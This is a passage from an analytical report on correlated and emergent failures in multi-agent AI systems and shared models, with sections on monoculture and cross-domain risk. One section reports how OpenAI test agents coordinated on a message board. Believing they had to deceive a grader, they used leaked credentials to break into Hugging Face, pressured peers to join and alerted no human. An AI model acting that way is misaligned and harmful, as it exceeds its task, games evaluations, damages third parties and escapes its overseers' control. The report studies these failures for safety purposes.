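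The results also depended heavily on the task. With a coordinator, success in financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. One job took a single agent three steps, but a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the inventory and make the object. Part of the drop came from the fixed limit on text, since messages between agents used up text they needed for the work. A company willing to pay for more text might see a smaller drop.

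A coordinator can reduce a team's failures if it catches errors, but one that passes on whatever it receives makes errors spread more efficiently. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the case in which agents make independent errors and any uncorrected error makes the team fail. If five agents each make an error 4% of the time, the team fails about 18% of the time, or 4.6 times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the team's failure rate drops to about 5%. But when *From Spark to Fire* fitted its model to a team with a central agent, the estimated correction rate was zero and the error reached the whole team.

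Most of this research covers teams that work for one owner and share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that serve different people and hold private information. Some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues listed disappear in this setting because each agent keeps its own history. Others get worse, and new ones appear. For example, an agent may act loyally to one person but fail another by the same action, so deciding what counts as a mistake requires choosing whose interests to judge it by. Companies that test only their own agent teams will not see these failures.

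### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

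OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness to get the hidden data, or flag. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, although its developers didn't intend this. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, which was not designed to keep its users apart.

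On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave messages in the store, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack grew out of a mistaken assumption. Within hours the agents had found a way to generate the flag for any task, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to reject flags obtained that way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive one. Their assumption had some basis, because the published ExploitGym software does include a check of this kind, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of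 the report on the forum LessWrong.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. The next morning it gained access to files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon another agent became able to run its own programs there, and the group spread through Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking the company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

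The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of their motives. The investigators had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work, and 21 in helping other agents or the group as a whole. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

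The investigators found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that actually alerted anyone.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of a longer series of events, and let the company redact non-public information. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the rest ran on an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and sometimes contained mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the figures on motives.

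### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The clearest example is what the group learned about grading. A single agent can't observe grading because its run ends when it submits its answer. Some agents in the group left behind programs that reported to the others after submission, and one of these reports revealed part of the command that started the grading.

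Such experiments often required an agent to risk its own task for the group's benefit. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but the others persuaded it to end its run early.

The agents also organised themselves. One of them sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The group developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing plans, and later added digital signatures to stop agents from impersonating one another. Seven months earlier, Darius and colleagues had included agents developing their own communication among the risks in their smart grid.

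This organisation did not reliably prevent risky actions. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. But the same rules sometimes restrained the group. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

It is harder to tell whether the group made agents *willing* to do something they would otherwise have refused. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. The share had been about 20% before an agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. This looks like peer pressure, but the agents may have joined simply because the attack had started to work. To separate the two explanations, the investigators would have needed similar agents that knew about the opportunity but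 not about the group. They had records only of agents that had used the message board, and could not run the main model again.

Other evidence suggests that the agents were already willing to misbehave. Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board, and individual agents made the main discoveries. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations without any group to encourage them. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The group probably increased what the agents could achieve more than it changed what they were willing to do.

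No single agent was essential. An earlier set of agents had also built a message board, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it replaced the software store. New agents started running the next evening and were also sending messages within a day. The break-in was still a discrete failure under the replacement test, because proper isolation would have kept the group from forming. A more cautious model would probably have prevented it too, since identical copies of a model count as one component. The case therefore only partly supports the thesis. The agents were already flawed individually, but combining them made the existing fault far more harmful, and testing them one at a time would not have shown how much.

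### Design faults and weak models

A sceptic could describe most of these failures as ordinary design faults. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared place to write. Some LessWrong readers argued that AI companies should stop using ExploitGym because so many of its tasks push agents towards cheating. Cemri and colleagues raised their agent teams' success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points by changing the design but not the model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that designers could predict a team's likely failures from its specification, though the evidence comes from a small experiment.

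Many of the failures are preventable, so this objection is partly right. But a fault in how a team is put together is still a fault of the team as a whole, and nobody will find it by testing the members separately. The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that such failures are unforeseeable. If designers can predict them from a specification, the teams have less interactive complexity than they seem to.

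Another objection is that weak models caused the failures and better ones will remove them. Cemri and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are several generations old, and newer models have overtaken even the best ones that Kim and colleagues tested. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, more capable models did better overall, and adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Companies with strong models may therefore need fewer teams of agents, at least for tasks that one agent can handle.

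Better models will probably reduce miscoordination, which is largely a lack of skill, though Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would fix it. There is less reason to expect them to reduce conflict, since a more capable agent at the port would book the spare slots faster. Collusion could become more common, because keeping prices high or organising hundreds of hackers takes skill. OpenAI's agents were far more capable than the ones Cemri and colleagues studied, and they divided up work, shared results and kept promises well enough to break into another company. Developers want these same abilities in a team of agents. One researcher noted that OpenAI's agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may be why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board.

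## How shared models and suppliers make separate institutions fail together

Institutions that share a model or supplier can fail together without affecting one another. This differs from the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents exchanged messages, and the smart grid, where the battery agents all reacted to a price that they moved together. Suppose five banks in five countries use the same AI model to screen payments for fraud. One night the developer releases a version that mistakes wages for fraud, and by morning all five banks have blocked their customers' pay.

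This is a common-cause failure. The shared source can be a model, a set of training data, a cloud company that runs everyone's software, or a decision-making habit that different models have picked up separately. If the shared source is a single model, the failure is discrete by the replacement test, because identical copies count as one component and a working version would have let the wages through. But a regulator who examined each bank alone would have no way of knowing that the five small risks they saw were part of the same large risk.

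### Five firms and one shared cause

Imagine five firms that each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five firms fail in the same year is

0.01<sup>5</sup> = 0.0000000001

or 1 in 10 billion. Now let a tenth of each firm's failures come from a shared cause that always hits all five. That cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 a year. A joint failure has become ten million times as likely, although each firm is exactly as reliable as before.

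More generally, if *n* firms each fail with probability *p*, and a share *β* of those failures comes from the common cause, the chance that they all fail is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Adding firms shrinks only the second term. With *β* at a tenth, the chance of a joint failure is about 1 in 925 for two firms and 1 in 1,000 for either five or fifty. Backups have the same limit if they run on the same model as the system they replace. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to fleets of AI agents, where redundancy reduces failures peculiar to one agent but not those from the shared model. Its numbers are illustrative too, and it treats estimating such risks from real deployments as an unsolved problem. The formula therefore shows that the risk depends heavily on *β*, for which nobody has a good figure.

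The shared cause makes some failures happen together but leaves their average number unchanged, at one every 20 years across the five firms. This does additional harm only if a joint failure costs more than five separate ones. Suppose one failure costs $10 million, because the firm's customers can go to the other four, but a failure of all five costs $1 billion, because customers have no alternative. Independent failures then cost an average of $500,000 a year. With the shared cause, the average is 0.045 × $10 million for separate failures plus 0.001 × $1 billion for joint ones, or $1.45 million a year. If a joint failure cost only $50 million, the shared cause would not change the average annual cost.

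### Concentration and correlation

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, distinguishes two ways that companies can come to share a cause of failure. Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that concentration arises when many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, and that correlation arises when systems from different providers fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision logic.

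Reliance on the same few models and suppliers is common and fairly easy to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of general-purpose models support applications in healthcare, finance and education. A bank can find some of these dependencies by asking its suppliers what their products run on, though it may also have to ask the suppliers' suppliers.

Correlation is harder to see because nothing stops working. According to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), it may become visible only when complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies. It is also harder to repair. If the five banks had bought five different models that all mistook wages for fraud, five developers would each have a fault to find. A bank that replaced its model with another developer's might buy the same fault again.

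Zurich and the university also sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. This supports treating attribution and scale as separate questions, since a risk with an identifiable cause can still hit many companies at once, and an error confined to one company can be hard to explain. But the zones are conceptual and have no probabilities attached, and the study relied on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Insurers have good reason to study the subject, though, because they can spread risk only if their customers' losses are largely independent. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the researchers identified possible exposures but did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. One of the researchers' examples, the CrowdStrike outage, did not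 involve AI.

Financial regulators are particularly worried about concentration. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 financial crisis, monitors risks that could spread across borders. On 31 August 2026 it published a letter to G20 finance ministers from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. Bailey told financial firms and their technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.

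In this scenario, the banks share a service provider, and AI matters because it may make attacks on that provider faster and cheaper. The banks need not use AI themselves. In its press release, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), the Board called for firms to be able to respond and recover, and for critical providers to be resilient. Martin adds that the letter calls for the ability to rebuild systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them. That would help after a joint failure, whatever caused it. The letter warns about what could happen. At the time, software companies were issuing more security fixes, but nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly disclosed flaws.

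### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers can measure how correlated models' errors are by giving many models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

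Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Buying both models would therefore have given a customer almost no variety.

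These models are now old, but newer research has found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

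*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For equally accurate forecasters whose errors all have correlation *r* with one another, averaging *n* forecasts is as good as averaging

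*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

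Errors in test questions can also make models seem to fail together more often than they do. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all of them failed the same 160. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. At least some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed, so some of the shared answers marked wrong may have been right.

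*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often two models are wrong on the same question from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Identical wrong answers are especially dangerous when one model checks another, because a shared mistake looks like confirmation. Five banks can all block wages when their models are all wrong, even if each model gives a different reason. Kim and Garg's leaderboard figures measure identical answers, so they are more relevant to checking than to simultaneous breakdowns.

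### When the better tool makes the group worse off

All these examples involve a mistake, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can do harm even when it works as intended and is more accurate than what it replaced. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop.

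In their basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking produced by an algorithm. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked available candidate, and candidates accept any offer.

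The argument needs two conditions:

- **An independent opinion is useful.** When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list.
- **A weaker competitor is useful.** The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking, because it will have left better people behind.

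Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off if both use it than if neither does. Each firm still does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

A small case shows how. Take three candidates worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. The recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, the average value of a firm's hire is then:

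| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiter** | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | $127,700 | $123,600 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get $123,600 each, when they would have got $124,100 each with their recruiters. The algorithm improves the first hire, but the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice and loses the chance of an independent opinion spotting someone the algorithm underrated.

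This is a system-level failure by the replacement test. Nothing malfunctions, and both firms would be just as badly off if they both switched to an equally accurate algorithm from another vendor. Testing the algorithm at one firm would show only that it was better than the recruiter.

But the loss is small, and it depends on the algorithm being only modestly better than the recruiters. In the example above, the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm does better to keep its recruiter when the other uses the algorithm, and above it, both firms gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%, and one with three firms in which the average value of a hire drops only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears in another standard model, Plackett–Luce, because an independent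 ranking has no advantage over a shared one there. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves other models open.

The assumption that recruiters make independent mistakes also favors people in the comparison with the algorithm. If recruiters at both firms overrate graduates of the same few universities, they already form a monoculture, and switching to the algorithm reduces variety by less.

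Kim and Garg's team tested some of these predictions with real résumés and 20 language models. The best applicants were less likely to find jobs when every firm used the same model than under the other ways of assigning models. But firms did best when each used one of the newest models. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen ones did, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

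### The case for sharing

The most common fear about monoculture in hiring is that one algorithm could shut a person out of every job. In Kim and Garg's simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would have got no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but using different models did not give applicants an independent chance at each firm.

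Raghavan has since argued that this fear is exaggerated. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. A candidate the first firm rejects may be the next firm's top choice, because the first firm's hire is no longer available. With two jobs and three candidates in random order, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out either way.

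This reply is strong for hiring but weaker where places aren't limited. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms took everyone above a fixed score, more people would get through if the firms used different algorithms. Lending may be closer to that case, because a bank can refuse everyone below a certain score and leave the money unlent. The five banks that blocked wages had no fixed number of payments to make either.

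Sharing also has practical advantages. Hedden and Raghavan think discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm, because with many algorithms they also depend on how the rankings combine and who hires first. A developer can fix a shared model once for every customer, whereas separate models must each be fixed, and the slowest firm stays exposed in the meantime. A widely used system also attracts more researchers and auditors, but more attackers too.

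A shared system may therefore fail much less often. Suppose each of the five firms has its own system with a 1% yearly chance of failure, and they could all switch to a single professional service with a 0.2% chance. The average number of firm failures would drop from 0.05 a year to 0.01, but every failure would hit all five firms. If a separate failure costs $10 million, the old systems' failures cost $500,000 a year on average. The shared service's failures cost less than that if a joint failure costs under $250 million, or 25 times as much as a single one. Sharing is probably the safer choice for a tool that drafts marketing emails, but it may not be for a payment system that people need to buy food.

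Hedden and Raghavan find the loss of independent information a more convincing objection to shared algorithms than the fear of exclusion. If a shared algorithm is only as good as each of the many it replaces, variety is better. They suggest combining the algorithms into one ensemble, which could do at least as well as using them separately, but they aren't sure that this is practical. An ensemble would preserve the variety, but a fault in the software that combines the algorithms would still affect every firm.

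### When diversity is worth its cost

The value of a second system depends on its purpose. A backup for outages needs to keep working when the main system stops, so it should not depend on the same model or cloud company. This is why Zurich recommended that companies map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can switch to an alternative. The backup can be slower or less accurate because it runs only occasionally. A model that checks another's answers runs all the time, so its accuracy matters much more.

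Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for that trade-off. If two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

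They tested 15 models from five families (groups of related models) and, in one set of measurements, found an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. Using these figures in the formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims would together let through 9.8% if they came from the same family and 8.2% if they came from different families. If the checker from the other family accepted 30% of false claims instead, the mixed pair would let through 10.8%, which is more than the same-family pair. Two models from the same family that each accepted 15% would let through 6.8%.

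Mixing model families had an even smaller measured benefit. The rate at which models accepted the same false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading their internal activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. Having different suppliers is therefore weak evidence that models will fail independently.

Companies can measure part of the overlap in models' errors even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. This check misses consistent mistakes, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a training method meant to prevent some of this overlap by limiting how often individually accurate predictors are wrong together.

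Even when a group of firms would benefit from using different models, a single firm may have no reason to switch. A bank that chooses a slightly worse fraud model to be different bears all the extra losses, while the benefit of having one bank still open when the others' shared model fails goes largely to other banks' customers. An insurer that covers all five banks would pay for a joint failure, so it has a reason to charge them more for relying on the same model, but it can do so only if it knows which models they use. Researchers from Zurich and St. Gallen noted that especially large losses may need schemes that governments help to fund, as some already do for natural disasters and terrorism.

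## How a weakness in one domain is amplified by capabilities in another

A risk is harder to foresee when the weakness is in one field and the technology that aggravates it comes from another. A hospital's old software, for example, becomes more dangerous when an AI company releases a model that is good at finding flaws in code, even if nothing at the hospital has changed. By contrast, an insurer worried about five banks relying on one model can ask the banks what they use.

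The argument for such cross-domain amplification has three premises:

1. Domain A has a weakness.
2. An AI capability from domain B makes that weakness easier to reach, faster to act on or costlier to recover from.
3. The people who guard domain A do not watch domain B.

The weakness and the capability are together enough to make harm at the hospital more likely or worse. The hospital doesn't respond in time because no one is watching. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI risk to be harder to manage, and its reasons mostly support the premise about capabilities.

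The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the capability helps attackers more than defenders. If the hospital's software supplier uses the same model to find and repair the flaws first, the risk may fall.

### When threat and vulnerability move together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government agency estimates the chance that criminals will attack the hospital in a given year, while the hospital estimates the chance that an attack would succeed. Each chance is 0.1 in half of all years and 0.9 in the other half. Both teams correctly report an average of 0.5, and multiplying the two averages gives a 0.25 chance of a successful attack. But the true figure depends on whether the bad years coincide:

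| The two chances | Half of the years | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise and fall together | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Move in opposite directions | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |

In general, for a threat *T* and a vulnerability *V*,

average of *TV* = (average of *T*) × (average of *V*) + covariance of *T* and *V*

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is 0.16 in the top row and −0.16 in the bottom row, and it would be zero if the two chances were unrelated. Neither team can calculate it from its own figures alone, because it depends on how the two teams' figures vary together.

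AI could raise or lower the covariance between threat and vulnerability. If criminals use a new model to find a flaw in a hospital's software before anyone else does, attacks become more common just when they are most likely to succeed. The covariance falls if a wave of attacks on other hospitals prompts this one to repair its systems, since its vulnerability is then low while the threat is high.

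In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the standard formula ignores correlations among its terms, that people can interpret the terms in different ways, and that its scores don't show how best to spend a defence budget. The Federation of American Scientists cites his article when it warns against reading the formula literally.

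*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a later reply to a critic, adds that leaving out the correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. Suppose a clinic near the hospital has a threat and vulnerability of 0.6 each, every year. The formula gives the clinic 0.36 and the hospital 0.25, so the clinic seems to need the money more. But if the hospital's threat and vulnerability are high in the same years, its true figure is 0.41 and the money should go there instead.

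Cox also objected that risks estimated with the formula do not simply add up. This matters for cross-domain risk because people often assume that two dangers together must be worse than their sum. Suppose a town has a 10% chance each year of losing its electricity and, independently, a 10% chance of losing its telephones. Either failure alone costs $1 million, so separate assessments would give a total expected loss of $200,000 a year.

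If simultaneous power and phone failures cost $20 million because nobody can call an ambulance, the true expected loss is $380,000. But if they cost only $1.2 million, because shops already closed by the power cut lose little more when the phones fail, the true expected loss is $192,000, slightly less than the sum. Showing that two domains amplify each other therefore requires evidence about what happens when both fail.

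### Attackers who can look before they choose

An attacker, unlike a flood, can investigate a target before choosing it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how this can make a sensible defence wasteful. In its main example, an attacker can try only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

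A conventional assessment predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender spends the whole budget on stopping it. Now suppose the two targets stay the same, but the attacker becomes able to research in advance whether plan B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker switches to plan A. Defending only against B then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while spreading the budget across both plans saves 576,000.

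Brown and Cox were writing about terrorism in general, but their example fits the amplification argument closely. If AI made this kind of research easy, progress in a field that defence planners had no reason to follow could make their plan the wrong one.

Brown and Cox also point out that better information can deter attackers. An attacker who can investigate both plans will find 28% of the time that neither would work, and will not attack. But every attack that does go ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises to 72%, from 60% when the attacker can do no research.

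These examples prove that separate assessments can mislead, but not that AI often causes this. Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence that limits the worst expected loss across everything the attacker might plausibly know. This is useful when nobody knows how much a new AI model has helped attackers.

### The objection from long chains

The main objection to the amplification thesis is that its frightening scenarios require many things to go wrong in sequence. Some of the steps also require materials, equipment and hands-on skill that software can't supply, and defenders can use the same AI.

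Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from an initial failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. Blocking an essential step reduces the risk of the whole pathway. If a disaster needs five steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its overall chance is about 3%. A safeguard that cuts the chance of any one step to 5% lowers the overall chance to about 0.3%.

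The same arithmetic partly supports the other side. If a general-purpose technology raises the chance of each of five steps from 50% to 80%, the chance of the disaster rises from about 3% to about 33%. A specialist who looked at one step would see only a moderate increase. There may also be several routes to the same disaster. With ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about a quarter. This is why Sienicki and Sienicki want analysts to look for alternative routes before judging the overall risk.

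The weight of the objection depends on the evidence for each link. In the three cases below, "observed" means something has happened in the real world, "tested" means researchers have demonstrated it under controlled conditions, and "conjectured" means it rests on argument alone.

### Software flaws and the rush to repair them

The best evidence for amplification comes from software. Many organisations run old programs with flaws that nobody has found or had time to fix. AI is now good at finding these flaws, which affects airlines, banks and government offices that have nothing to do with AI research.

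The clearest example is PHP, a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit drew attention to one serious flaw in 2024. The volunteers and staff responsible for PHP's security made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking other software or slowing it down. They also knew of no way for an attacker to use the flaw to take over a computer, so work on a repair stopped and started for months.

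In 2026 researchers scanned PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 August someone at the security company Calif reported two related flaws, which OpenAI and two other security companies also found. The reports made the danger clear, and fixing the flaws became the PHP Foundation's top priority. One of the flaws was at least two years old, but it became an emergency only once researchers had a new ability to find and understand it.

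The foundation had planned to release the repair to everyone at once, but Calif accidentally published a video that revealed details, and rumours spread. The foundation then brought the release forward by a day. By its account, the software company Chainguard published the repair before the agreed time, so attackers could study it while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

Attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. The repair therefore lowers the vulnerability of every computer that installs it but raises the threat to every computer that doesn't. For the slowest organisations, threat and vulnerability rise together, as in the 0.41 case. There may be many such organisations, since Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the repair. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages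 are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, write that Google has also reported that criminals use AI to work backwards from repairs to the flaws behind them.

Some organisations decided it was safer to go offline. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reported that on 21 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites while they dealt with the flaws. Greig puts the number of sites in the hundreds.

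The PHP repairs were part of a much larger increase. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites figures from the security company Qualys showing that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It also quotes a security executive as saying that emergency repairs go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing.

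Even careful repairs become risky in such numbers. If each repair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, 60 repairs would cause at least one breakdown about 6% of the time, and 1,200 would do so about 70% of the time. This calculation is simplified, because companies bundle many repairs into one update and test the bundle. Still, a service can become less reliable even though no individual repair is worse than before.

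### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures in the middle of November seemed to confirm this fear. Grantham-Philips and her colleagues list the explanations that the organisations gave:

- **Microsoft** lost email and other office services worldwide because of a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. It said that AI was not the cause but did not immediately explain what the fix was for.
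- **The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)** stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours because of a fault in its network.
- **United Airlines** delayed departures because of an outage in its own systems.
- **JPMorgan Chase** delayed customers' payments because of a software bug.
- **Apple** lost several services after an internal update.
- **Marriott** had a technical problem that stopped people signing in to its website and app.
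- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** lost an internal network for classified information during what it described as scheduled routine maintenance.

The NSA's outage is the only one that officials have publicly linked to flaws found by AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that repairs following the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart, including at the NSA. His account and the agency's may both be true, since routine maintenance can include installing repairs.

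Officials found no evidence that the outages were connected. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated attack. Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026) reported that the FBI's deputy director told Congress the same. Earlier, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had confused matters by suggesting on television that AI might have caused the grounding of flights.

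Later accounts of the FAA ground stop differ on its cause, but neither involves AI or a hurried security repair. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the agency's network contractor, L3Harris, blamed two types of router that could not work together. Replacing a copper telephone circuit with optical fibre had made the conflict worse, and the network was overwhelmed by its own messages. The trouble spread to 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the head of the FAA instead gave the preliminary cause as the "bad installation" of a router, which could not configure itself because of a fault in the main fibre line.

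The links in this case therefore have very different support:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Widely used software contains serious old flaws | Observed |
| AI finds such flaws quickly | Observed |
| Organisations install many more repairs, some in a hurry | Observed |
| Some repairs cause outages | Observed, mostly on a small scale |
| A repair for an AI-found flaw caused the NSA outage | Observed, on one official's account |
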